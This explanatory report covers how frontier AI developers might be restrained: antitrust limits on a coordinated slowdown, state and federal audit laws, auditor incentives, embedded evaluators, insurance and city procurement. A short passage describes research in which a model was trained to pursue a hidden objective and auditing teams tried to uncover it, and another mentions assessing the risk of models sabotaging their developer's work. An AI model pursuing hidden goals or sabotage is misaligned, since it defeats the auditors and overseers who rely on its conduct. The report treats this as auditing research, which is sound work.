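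A company that obeys a binding government limit is following the law, but one that acts on official encouragement may have no antitrust protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices pointed out that federal officials had known about their programme. The Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval did not make the programme lawful. The ruling matters for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic because the White House told them to settle safety standards among themselves.

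### Buist v. Anthropic

Six days later, on 18 September, four subscribers from Florida and California filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in the federal court for the Northern District of California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI). According to Arab 48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026), the plaintiffs want to represent individual Americans who bought a subscription to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini on or after 12 September.

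The plaintiffs claim that the four companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly than they otherwise would have. In their complaint, which CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes, they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is almost word for word the *Professional Engineers* argument. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, and they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

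The evidence is nearly all public, as Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains:

- Amodei's essay counts as the offer.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Demis Hassabis replied favourably the same day, which counts as acceptance.
- Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption.
- The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

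The complaint also cites a July statement by senior AI employees about the pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The complaint contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reports that Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The plaintiffs argue that his request shows the companies knew the legal risk, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows they went ahead anyway.

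This is fairly weak evidence of an agreement to slow down. Musk's endorsement was only three words, "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Altman fully endorsed the plan. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new abilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Nobody named a speed, a date or a penalty. Lehane's remark is potentially more damaging, but the three companies were working on the Standards Authority at the time, so their meetings may have been about tests and reporting rules. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs would most want to find out what happened in those meetings.

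The alleged harm is that subscribers get less for their money when models improve more slowly. To prove it, the plaintiffs would have to show how good the models would have been without the agreement. OpenAI had already paused some training in August because of its own accident, so they would also have to separate the effects of that delay from those of any later agreement. But if the slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth just $1 less, ten million subscribers would lose $120 million a year, or $360 million after trebling.

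The plaintiffs have asked for a jury trial, treble damages and an order forbidding joint limits on the pace of development, computing power, training or release dates. SpaceXAI tried to split off its part of the case and send it to arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to split the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision did not settle whether there was an agreement or whether such an agreement would be illegal.

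The same companies also face a suit with the opposite aim. In November Public Citizen and other non-profits sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models at all. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's unfair business practices laws and allege a public nuisance. If they won, each developer would have to obey a court order, which is legally much safer than promising a rival that it will stop.

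### What officials have said

The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption, and the administration's response was hostile. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, wider than the "narrow waiver" in Amodei's essay. David Sacks called the request a pretext for building a cartel. According to The Indian Express, President Trump opposed new regulation and said the existing criminal and civil justice system could deal with wrongdoing.

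The Justice Department seems to have made no public statement about pacing. According to a journalist cited by Clubic, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), told a conference that Trump would have the last word on all AI policy. This is almost no help to a company that wants to know whether it may sign an agreement, because the president's view could change and a private plaintiff can sue regardless of his view.

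An investigation would burden the companies even if it found nothing. According to Clubic, it could last for years, require millions of pages of documents and involve the devices of several hundred employees. Congress seems no more open to an exemption than the White House. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said at a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies.

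### What existing law already protects

Congress has made some room for cooperation on research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, passed in 1984 and renamed in 1993, requires courts to judge joint research, development, testing and production ventures under the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, anyone who sues over the notified activities can recover only actual damages, not triple damages.

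A joint laboratory for testing models would fit this law well, but a limit on each member's own training runs would not, because the Act excludes most agreements that restrict members' research outside the joint venture. It also excludes unnecessary exchanges of information about prices, sales and marketing.

A 2004 amendment extended similar protection to organisations that develop standards, provided their procedures are open, balanced among interests and subject to appeal. The Standards Authority might qualify if it admitted outsiders. But the amendment does not protect the companies that take part in such an organisation's work, so a founding company that abused the process would still face treble damages.

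Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might also help with a slowdown in an emergency. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Congress mainly had shortages in mind, so an agreement to produce less of an advanced technology would be an awkward fit. Such an agreement would also need support from an administration that has rejected the idea.

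### Should Congress grant an exemption?

Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption. Some thought genuine safety work could already be distinguished from a cartel under existing law, and one suggested that a standards organisation could do that work without changing the law. Another preferred binding rules on frontier AI to any private arrangement. The Chamber is a business lobby that chose the contributors, and it gave no vote count, but it found this opposition across a range of political views.

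The more common position was that agencies should give guidance. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed agreement, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Lawfare, a legal site, published a proposal that the two agencies reinstate and update their guidance, so companies would know that good-faith safety research falls under the rule of reason. Such guidance would help with shared tests and incident reports, but it would not have stopped the *Buist* lawsuit, because a Justice Department letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs.

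One contributor to the Chamber's survey objected to relying on existing law alone because agencies and courts might then weigh safety against competition, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids. That objection strengthens the case for a statute, although the contributor preferred agency guidance because it is easier to amend.

Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter plainly beneficial collaboration. A statutory safe harbour would address this by listing what companies may do together and protecting them from suits for those activities. It is also probably the only way to make a true pacing agreement legally safe. When Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated and verified pause, Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, pointed to antitrust law as a possible obstacle.

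Critics think the exemption would mainly protect the companies asking for it. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The French developer Mistral complained that some incumbents wanted regulation "designed to favour them over competitors". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would put new companies out of business before they could compete.

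The strength of this objection depends on the agreement. Compulsory audits and certificates burden small developers most, so they could well entrench the leaders. A pause that bound only the leading companies would do the opposite, because smaller ones could use the time to catch up. The worst case would be a limit imposed on all developers after the leaders had already passed it. A safe harbour could reduce this danger if it covered only named risks, expired after a year or two, let newcomers join on equal terms and required a government observer to be present, though Hawley would probably still oppose it.

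### Europe's car makers

European competition law is structured differently but would also make an agreement to slow down legally difficult. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and lists agreements to limit "technical development" as an example. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding on technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler also took part but was not fined because it revealed the cartel.

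The car makers had held technical meetings for years, which was not illegal in itself. Their offence concerned AdBlue, a liquid that removes harmful nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. They agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should go between refills. In doing so, they avoided competing to clean the exhaust better than the law required. The Commission did not object to some of their other cooperation, such as a common design for the filler neck.

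AI developers that agree on a safety standard must therefore treat it as a minimum. Four labs that agreed to test for biological dangers would have little in common with the car makers, as long as each was free to test more strictly. They would be doing much the same thing as the car makers if they also agreed that none would adopt or advertise stronger safeguards than the others. Roger Alford, a law professor at Notre Dame and a former senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, warned in Clubic that a joint decision not to deploy safety measures could lead to similar accusations in the United States.

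An agreement to slow down for safety is a harder case, and EU law treats it more flexibly than American law does. Article 101(3) allows a restrictive agreement if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and preserves some competition. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to approve an agreement among nearly all of Europe's washing-machine makers to stop producing their least efficient models. It accepted higher prices for some machines because buyers would save on electricity and the environment would benefit.

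The labs could make a similar argument, but they would have to prove it. That would be harder for them than for the washing-machine makers, who could calculate the electricity saved, because nobody can calculate how many accidents a six-month pause would prevent. The Commission can already restrict a dangerous model under the AI Act, which makes it harder to claim that a private agreement is necessary. An exemption from Congress would not protect the labs in Europe, because EU competition law can apply to agreements that affect European customers even when all the companies are American.

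## Can auditors and insurers hold developers to a standard?

An auditor or insurer can restrain several developers without an agreement among them, because each developer signs its own contract. This avoids most of the antitrust problems of a pacing agreement. But the developer is usually the customer, so it can switch to a more lenient auditor or a cheaper insurer unless a law or a large buyer prevents it.

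### A market in regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed using that choice deliberately. Their paper *Regulatory Markets* (2023) describes a system in which the government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk that a model helps somebody build a biological weapon. A public agency licenses private regulators whose methods seem able to achieve those outcomes. Every developer must buy oversight from a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The agency supervises the regulators and can take away their licences.

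One argument for private regulators is that governments know too little to write good rules themselves. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, observes that most people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them and have promised to keep those companies' secrets. Private regulators could pay enough to hire some of these people, and would have a commercial reason to invent cheaper and more accurate tests.

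But they would also have a commercial reason to be lenient, so the arrangement works only if the agency can tell a good regulator from a lax one. The agency can't do that from results alone when disasters are rare. Suppose the government wants the chance of a catastrophe to stay below one in 10,000 per developer per year, and a lax regulator allows one in 1,000. If that regulator oversees five developers for ten years, there is still a 95% chance that no catastrophe happens (0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95), even though the risk is ten times the limit. The agency would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, which takes much of the expertise it hoped to get from regulators.

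Hadfield also proposes a national register of frontier models, which could supply the penalty that a private regulator lacks. Developers would confidentially tell the government how large a model is, what data went into it and what tests they had run. Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, much as employers check that a new employee may legally work. Suspending the registration would stop lawful sales, so a private regulator would have a strong penalty if its refusal to approve a model could lead to suspension.

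### California licenses auditors but requires no audits

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two laws that set up parts of such a market. The first, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria for designating independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organisations charge the developers they assess reasonable market rates, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result. The agency can suspend or end a designation for conflicts of interest, poor records or weak cybersecurity.

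The law expressly states that no developer has to hire an auditor, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. The law gives auditors no right of access, and an auditing organisation's annual report to the state covers its own methods and funding, not what it found at any developer.

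Under an earlier draft, courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model held a certificate, and an injured person would have had to rebut that presumption, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Legislators dropped the presumption, and under the final law an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit. Victims are better off without a presumption based on a certificate of unknown quality, but dropping it also removed developers' main reason to buy an audit.

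The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, anyone who sells audits of compliance with California's AI laws must first join a public register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the conditions. Auditors may not have a financial interest in the client beyond a reasonable fee, check systems they helped to build, or assign anyone to the audit who held a relevant job at the client in the past 12 months. They must list any gaps in the evidence or access they received. An early version would have made them wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the client. The final text bans job negotiations only while a person is working on the audit, so an auditor can start negotiating with the client as soon as that work ends.

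The audit report goes to the developer. If the report is unfavorable, AB 1405 imposes nothing on the developer, although an auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration.

### Illinois requires the audit

Unlike California, Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance, under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that Illinois is the first state to require this, and that the duty begins on 1 January 2028. The requirement applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

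According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Act also sets rules for auditors' access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results. People harmed by a violation cannot sue under it. McDermott says the state's attorney general and its emergency management agency enforce the Act, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says only the attorney general can. MultiState adds that auditors have about a year and a half to build the skills the law will require. None of these summaries mentions a licence for auditors, so developers may be able to hire anyone who meets the Act's test of independence.

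### The two checks in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, comes closest to a full regulatory market. LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed it still in a House committee in September. If it passes, it will displace state audit laws such as the one in Illinois.

According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, the bill involves two different checks: an ordinary auditor assesses whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, and a licensed verification organisation assesses whether that framework is good enough. The first check matters little without the second, since a developer could write an undemanding framework and follow it perfectly.

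The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an annual compliance audit of developers that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The developer would hire and pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would get access to whatever records, staff and systems it reasonably needed, though the developer could require it to work on the premises and forbid it to copy documents. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

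Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period would also have to retain a verification organisation licensed by a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. It would monitor the developer continuously, including its internal use of models, and report at least every six months. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate the wording first. The developer would then have 14 days to say how it would fix any problems, and the organisation would have seven more days to say whether the proposed fixes were enough.

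The bill is less clear about what follows a bad report than about deadlines. A developer that breaks its own framework violates the Act and can be fined up to $1 million a day. Under the second check, however, a developer can be fined for refusing access, failing to respond or misleading the government, but not for having inadequate safeguards. The under secretary could write regulations that make corrections compulsory, but the bill only requires the developer to describe the action it has taken or "intends to take". If the organisation finds an imminent risk of catastrophe, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says a provisional order can last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, which the Secretary can renew on a new finding.

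The bill's standard for safeguards is also generous to developers. Safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model expected to bring $100 billion in benefits would pass even with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage, because the expected damage is $50 billion. The benefits may go to different people from those who would suffer the damage. The developer will know more than the verifier about what the model might earn.

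Another clause protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms would take the work, because one disaster could cost far more than a small auditor will ever earn. But with this clause, a verifier's main reason to be careful would be the fear of losing its licence. The bill lets the government revoke the licence if models the verifier approved turn out to be unsafe, unless it had warned about the problem and the developer ignored the advice.

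| Law | Who licenses the auditor? | Who pays? | What access? | What follows a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | State agency | Developer may | None guaranteed | Nothing automatic |
| California AB 1405 | State register, without endorsement | Usually the developer | None guaranteed, but the auditor must report gaps | Nothing for the developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Apparently nobody | Developer hires the auditor | Set by the Act | State can enforce the Act |
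| FRONTIER bill, compliance audit | Nobody | Developer | Everything reasonably necessary | Fines for breaking the framework |
| FRONTIER bill, verification | Commerce Department | Developer hires; regulations would govern funding | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Plan for corrections; possible suspension if the risk is imminent |

### When the client picks the auditor

Under all of these laws, the developer either chooses its auditor or can decline to have one. Letting companies choose their auditors has long caused trouble in financial auditing. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding huge debts. Congress responded by banning auditors from selling most consulting to the companies they audit, giving the choice of auditor to independent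 directors, and creating a public board to inspect audit firms, but the audited company still pays the auditor.

Even if fees that depend on the result are banned, an auditor still has a conflict of interest because it wants the client to return next year. Suppose an auditor has three developers as clients, earns a profit of $2 million a year from each and expects to keep each for five years. A harsh report that loses one client costs it $10 million. If it writes a false report and the government finds out, it loses its licence and all three clients, worth $30 million. Honesty is then more profitable only if the chance of discovery is above one in three. A public agency that rechecked a fifth of all audits would not provide enough deterrence, even if it caught every false report it rechecked.

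If a third party assigned clients to auditors, an auditor would lose nothing by writing a harsh report, and even a small chance of being caught lying would be reason enough to be honest. This follows arithmetically from simple assumptions, but economists have also tested it on real auditors.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since the 1990s the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to have private auditors measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Factories chose and paid these auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). It covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the economists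 changed several things together:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Engineers revisited a random sample of factories soon after the audit and measured the same pollutants.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine soot and dust that damage lungs. The engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors decided to pass the factory first and then chose a number to fit. Auditors in the reformed group were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that exceeded the limit.

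The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties, including closure, for extreme cases. In a related experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same economists had the regulator inspect factories much more often. The extra inspections found more violations but did little to reduce average emissions, partly because the regulator had already been visiting the worst factories. Information helped reduce pollution when it was new to the regulator and the factory had reason to fear a penalty.

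The economists changed everything at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the fee or the checks. The result is still better evidence about auditors' incentives than anything yet available from AI.

### Could AI audits work the same way?

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. The FRONTIER bill already includes a fee to fund a register of developers, and Congress could add a levy to pay for audits. This would also help with the renewal problem, as long as the developer no longer chose the audit firm.

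Random assignment is harder for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, which had enough auditing firms to cover hundreds of factories. Only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model in depth, and some of their staff have worked at the companies concerned. Choosing at random from even three auditors still stops a developer from picking the most lenient one. But each new auditor must learn the company's systems from the beginning, and more outsiders see secrets that a foreign intelligence service would want. A three-year term followed by a compulsory change might be a reasonable compromise.

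The comparison is weakest when it comes to checks. An engineer can put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but two competent, honest teams could test the same model for a month and disagree about whether it gives a novice dangerous help. A public laboratory could still repeat particular tests to see whether it gets similar results.

A licensing agency could also test auditors by planting a fault in a model. Anthropic did something similar in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams, who did not know the goal, to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. The experiment involved only four teams and one model, but an agency could run such exercises regularly and publish the scores. The result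 is also a reason to prefer the access clauses in the FRONTIER bill to the Californian laws, which leave access to negotiation.

Even a perfectly honest AI audit would need something like the Gujarat regulator to enforce it. The chemical industry made audits compulsory but had no regulator to enforce its codes, and the audits made no discernible difference.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

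A developer that is audited once a year can train and use a model for a long time before any outsider sees it. Evaluators could instead work inside the company all year. This was the first of Amodei's three steps, and according to thezvi, developers have not yet fully done it.

METR had been moving in this direction before the promises. When it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI let it read some of the model's reasoning, which ordinary users cannot see, and answered a list of questions about how the model had been trained. In exchange, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication, a condition METR disclosed in the report. Two months later, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR published its own opinion after seeing material that Anthropic cut from the public version.

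Both arrangements gave outsiders information they would otherwise have lacked. But a company that can veto a report could block the finding the public most needs, and readers can't know how often that happens. A better contract would let the developer remove only trade secrets and dangerous technical details, and would let a third party settle disputes. The FRONTIER bill has a version of this for licensed verifiers. The developer must explain each redaction, and officials can ask the under secretary to review any that look too broad. The bill also requires the verifier to describe in its report any limits on its access.

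METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR then relies on donors for funding and still needs the companies' goodwill for access. That gives it a reason to soften its criticism of them.

Amodei models this arrangement on bank examiners, whose record suggests that evaluators who stay at a company for years may lose their independence. After the financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its examiners inside the largest banks had missed so much. His 2009 report described excessive deference to the banks, and one employee told him that new examiners were captured within three weeks. Examiners who work beside the same people every day come to depend on them for information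 and to see problems from their side. Regular rotation would help, as would a duty to report serious findings to an outside authority, because embedded evaluators who can report only to the company are much like its consultants.

### How an insurer could change a developer's conduct

Unlike an auditor, an insurer loses its own money if it misjudges the client. It can charge a careless developer more, leave part of the loss with the developer through a deductible, exclude dangerous activities from the policy, or refuse to pay if the developer broke the policy's safety terms. It can also inspect what it insures. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866 when boilers often exploded, became known for sending engineers to examine the ones it covered. An insurer that hires the auditor also has good reason to want an accurate report, as the mutual that covers American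 nuclear plants does.

But insurance can also make clients more careless, so its overall effect depends on whether it adds more care than it removes. In "When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?", Trout says insurance has a net regulatory effect if clients take closer to the right amount of care than they would without it.

First, insurance can improve a developer's conduct only if the developer would otherwise take too little care. If it already had good reasons to take enough, insurance could only weaken them. Trout thinks frontier developers have several reasons to take too little care. They may lack the assets to pay for a disaster or expect a government rescue. They are racing for market share, and much of the benefit of safety research goes to their rivals. He also expects young companies with optimistic founders to underestimate rare dangers. He sees more room for insurers to improve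 how developers guard against catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders than against ordinary product faults, since customers already punish a company whose product doesn't work.

Second, the insurer must be able and willing to do the correcting. This depends on the kind of client, risk and insurer, and on how insurers compete. Trout cites critics who have found insurers underpricing policies to win customers, and encouraging box-ticking or the concealment of evidence. In *Cyberinsurance Policy* (2022), Josephine Wolff argues that two decades of cyber insurance had done little to make companies more secure. Insurers lacked good data on which precautions worked, and attackers kept changing their methods, problems that also apply to AI.

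Trout therefore doesn't expect an ordinary insurance market to restrain AI developers. He recommends a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual owned by the developers it covers, for the catastrophic risks that most policies exclude. This insurer would not have to lower its standards to keep customers, and its members would have the same reason as the nuclear utilities to watch one another. He thinks this will happen only if the government makes the cover compulsory. He also thinks the mandate should bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the single company they insure, because a developer that owns its insurer still bears the risk itself.

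Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in this business. The company did not fund the research, and the monopoly he prefers might well leave it without customers. A mutual would also bring back some of the antitrust problem. In the United States, much of the insurance business is exempt from federal antitrust law where states regulate it, but the exemption does not cover boycotts. A developer refused cover by an insurer that its rivals own would probably claim that it was being boycotted.

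### A premium that leaves out most of the disaster

A developer can lose no more than it is worth. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages a court might award against it, and any company would be judgment-proof after a large enough disaster.

Suppose a developer is worth $20 billion, and each year there is a one in 1,000 chance that its model causes $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million a year. But the developer can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $20 million. Suppose also that a safety programme costing $100 million a year would halve the risk. It would reduce the expected damage by $250 million a year but save the developer only $10 million, so a developer that considered only its own finances would not pay for it.

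Insurance does not fix this by itself. If the insurer takes over all of the developer's liability and victims can't collect more than the policy limit, the developer will not willingly buy more than $20 billion of cover, because it has nothing more to protect. A fair premium, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, is then $20 million, which is 4% of the expected damage. If the insurer sees that the safety programme halves the risk, it can cut the premium by $10 million, which gives the developer the same incentive it had without insurance.

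| Compulsory cover | Fair annual premium | Premium saved by halving the risk | Worth paying $100 million for the safety programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $20 million | $10 million | No |
| $200 billion | $200 million | $100 million | Just |
| $500 billion | $500 million | $250 million | Yes |

A precaution that costs K and lowers the annual chance of disaster by Δp pays for itself only if the cover is at least K/Δp. Here that is $100 million divided by 0.0005, or $200 billion. Hurricane Katrina, the most expensive natural disaster for insurers, cost them roughly $100 billion in today's money. No private insurer could credibly promise twice that amount to one client, and an insurer that promises more than it can pay is itself judgment-proof.

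The example also assumes that the insurer knows the odds, but nobody does. With no record of AI catastrophes, an insurer might be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. It also couldn't spread the risk in the usual way, since a flaw in one popular model could hit thousands of policyholders at once. Compulsory insurance might still help even if the amount is below the ideal, because $20 billion of cover would give a start-up worth $1 billion much more reason to be careful. Requiring a company to find an insurer also gives somebody with money at stake a reason to inspect it.

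### What insurers sell now

The AI insurance on the market is mostly for businesses that use AI, and it covers much smaller losses. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has offered a product since 2018 that pays out if an AI system performs worse than its provider promised. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that cover losses from mistakes such as a chatbot giving customers false information. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, combines a safety standard, outside tests and insurance for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A company that fails the tests has to fix the problem to get cover, which is regulation by insurance on a small scale, although the company can still do business uninsured.

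Other insurers have been moving away from covering AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American industry, introduced wording in January 2026 that lets insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drew up an exclusion for almost any use of AI in several kinds of professional and management liability coverage. Fear of uninsured losses can make a company more careful. But an exclusion may change a developer's conduct very little, since the losses that insurers most want to exclude are often ones the developer could never have paid anyway.

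The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of insurance cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the true amount was much lower. OpenAI had also considered setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers. At the odds in the example above, a fair premium for $300 million of catastrophe cover would be $300,000 a year. Halving the risk would save the company $150,000, less than one engineer's salary. Private insurers are unlikely to offer hundreds of times more cover voluntarily. A government that wanted premiums to influence a frontier developer would have to make the cover compulsory and probably guarantee payment of the largest losses, as the US government has done for terrorism insurance since 2002. It would then have to charge developers for that guarantee according to their risk. Otherwise, it would be protecting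 them from the losses that were supposed to make them careful.

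## What can cities and regional governments control?

Governments below the national level can also make audits or insurance compulsory. American states have been passing laws for AI developers since 2025, and New York City is considering its own. A state can legislate on almost anything that the Constitution and Congress leave open, including contracts, property and compensation for injuries. A city has only the powers its state gives it, and the state can take them back. In practice, a city decides what people may build within its limits, sometimes runs the water or electricity supply, and chooses what its own departments buy.

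These powers affect frontier AI at different stages. City purchasing affects finished products. Building permits affect computing power, usually before anyone outside the company knows which models will run on it. A state law can apply to the developer, including its work before a release.

### Buying AI together

In 2023 staff in San José, California, asked software companies how their products handled privacy and data, and the companies were reluctant to answer. Officials elsewhere had encountered the same reluctance. About 50 public agencies met that November to form the GovAI Coalition, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that the coalition had more than 150 local, county and state agencies by the following March.

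The coalition's main tools are a form, called the AI FactSheet, and a set of standard clauses that cities can put in their contracts. The seller fills in the form with technical details about the product. A company can easily ignore one city's questions, but it has more reason to answer when 150 agencies ask the same ones.

The coalition still has little leverage over a frontier developer. If 1,000 agencies each spent $200,000 a year on one developer's models, they would provide 2% of the developer's revenue if it earned $10 billion a year. Many of them would also be buying from a smaller firm that rents access to the model and may know little about how the developer trained it.

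The coalition also can't bind its members. ArcaMax reports that San José is turning it into a non-profit with a $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation, and that board members will serve as individuals, not as representatives of their cities. The board could recommend against buying a particular model, but each city would decide for itself.

Barcelona, Amsterdam and New York founded a more international group, the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights, in 2018. To join, a city must have made a clear political commitment to digital rights and show that it is working on policies to protect them, according to the Global Cities Hub's *Cities Coalition for Digital Rights*. The group's founding text, *Our Principles & Declaration*, objects to "black box" algorithms that make unaccountable decisions. The coalition has since published a common format for registers in which cities list the algorithms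 they use. It also recommends that cities settle their concerns about a product before signing the contract.

Both groups deal with how cities use AI. Neither has any say over how a developer trains a model or uses it internally. If somebody else wrote a safety standard for frontier AI, the groups' clauses could usefully carry it into thousands of contracts.

### New York City's ten bills

New York City started with its own departments too. In November 2025 the New York City Council (2025) announced the GUARD Act, which set up an office to audit the AI tools that city agencies use and investigate complaints about them. In September 2026 the council's speaker, Julie Menin, presented a package that would go further by regulating what companies may sell in the city.

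AlleyWatch's *Should AI Be Regulated City by City?* (2026), an opinion piece critical of the package, sets out its main parts:

- Intro 2602 would forbid anyone to market, sell or deploy an AI model in the city unless a third party had validated it. Every system would need a "kill switch".
- Intro 2600 would let people sue an AI company for foreseeable harm if somebody exploited its failure to keep reasonable safeguards.
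- Intro 2603 would require disclosures about AI tools and ban misleading safety claims.
- Intro 2605 would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that the city recovers from AI companies.

The penalty under Intro 2602 is $25,000 per instance for both the business and the validator. Menin has said it would apply to each agent in a swarm, so a company running 1,000 unvalidated agents might owe $25 million.

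Business groups object that the bills cover far more than frontier models. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) presents the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's complaint that the definitions could cover routine office software and that companies would have to meet standards nobody has written yet. AlleyWatch asks whether a Brooklyn accounting firm that uses an AI assistant would count as "deploying" the model. That would be odd, since the firm could not inspect the model. The council could fix this by limiting the bill to developers above a certain size. It could also accept the auditors that California plans to designate, so the city would not have to judge validators itself.

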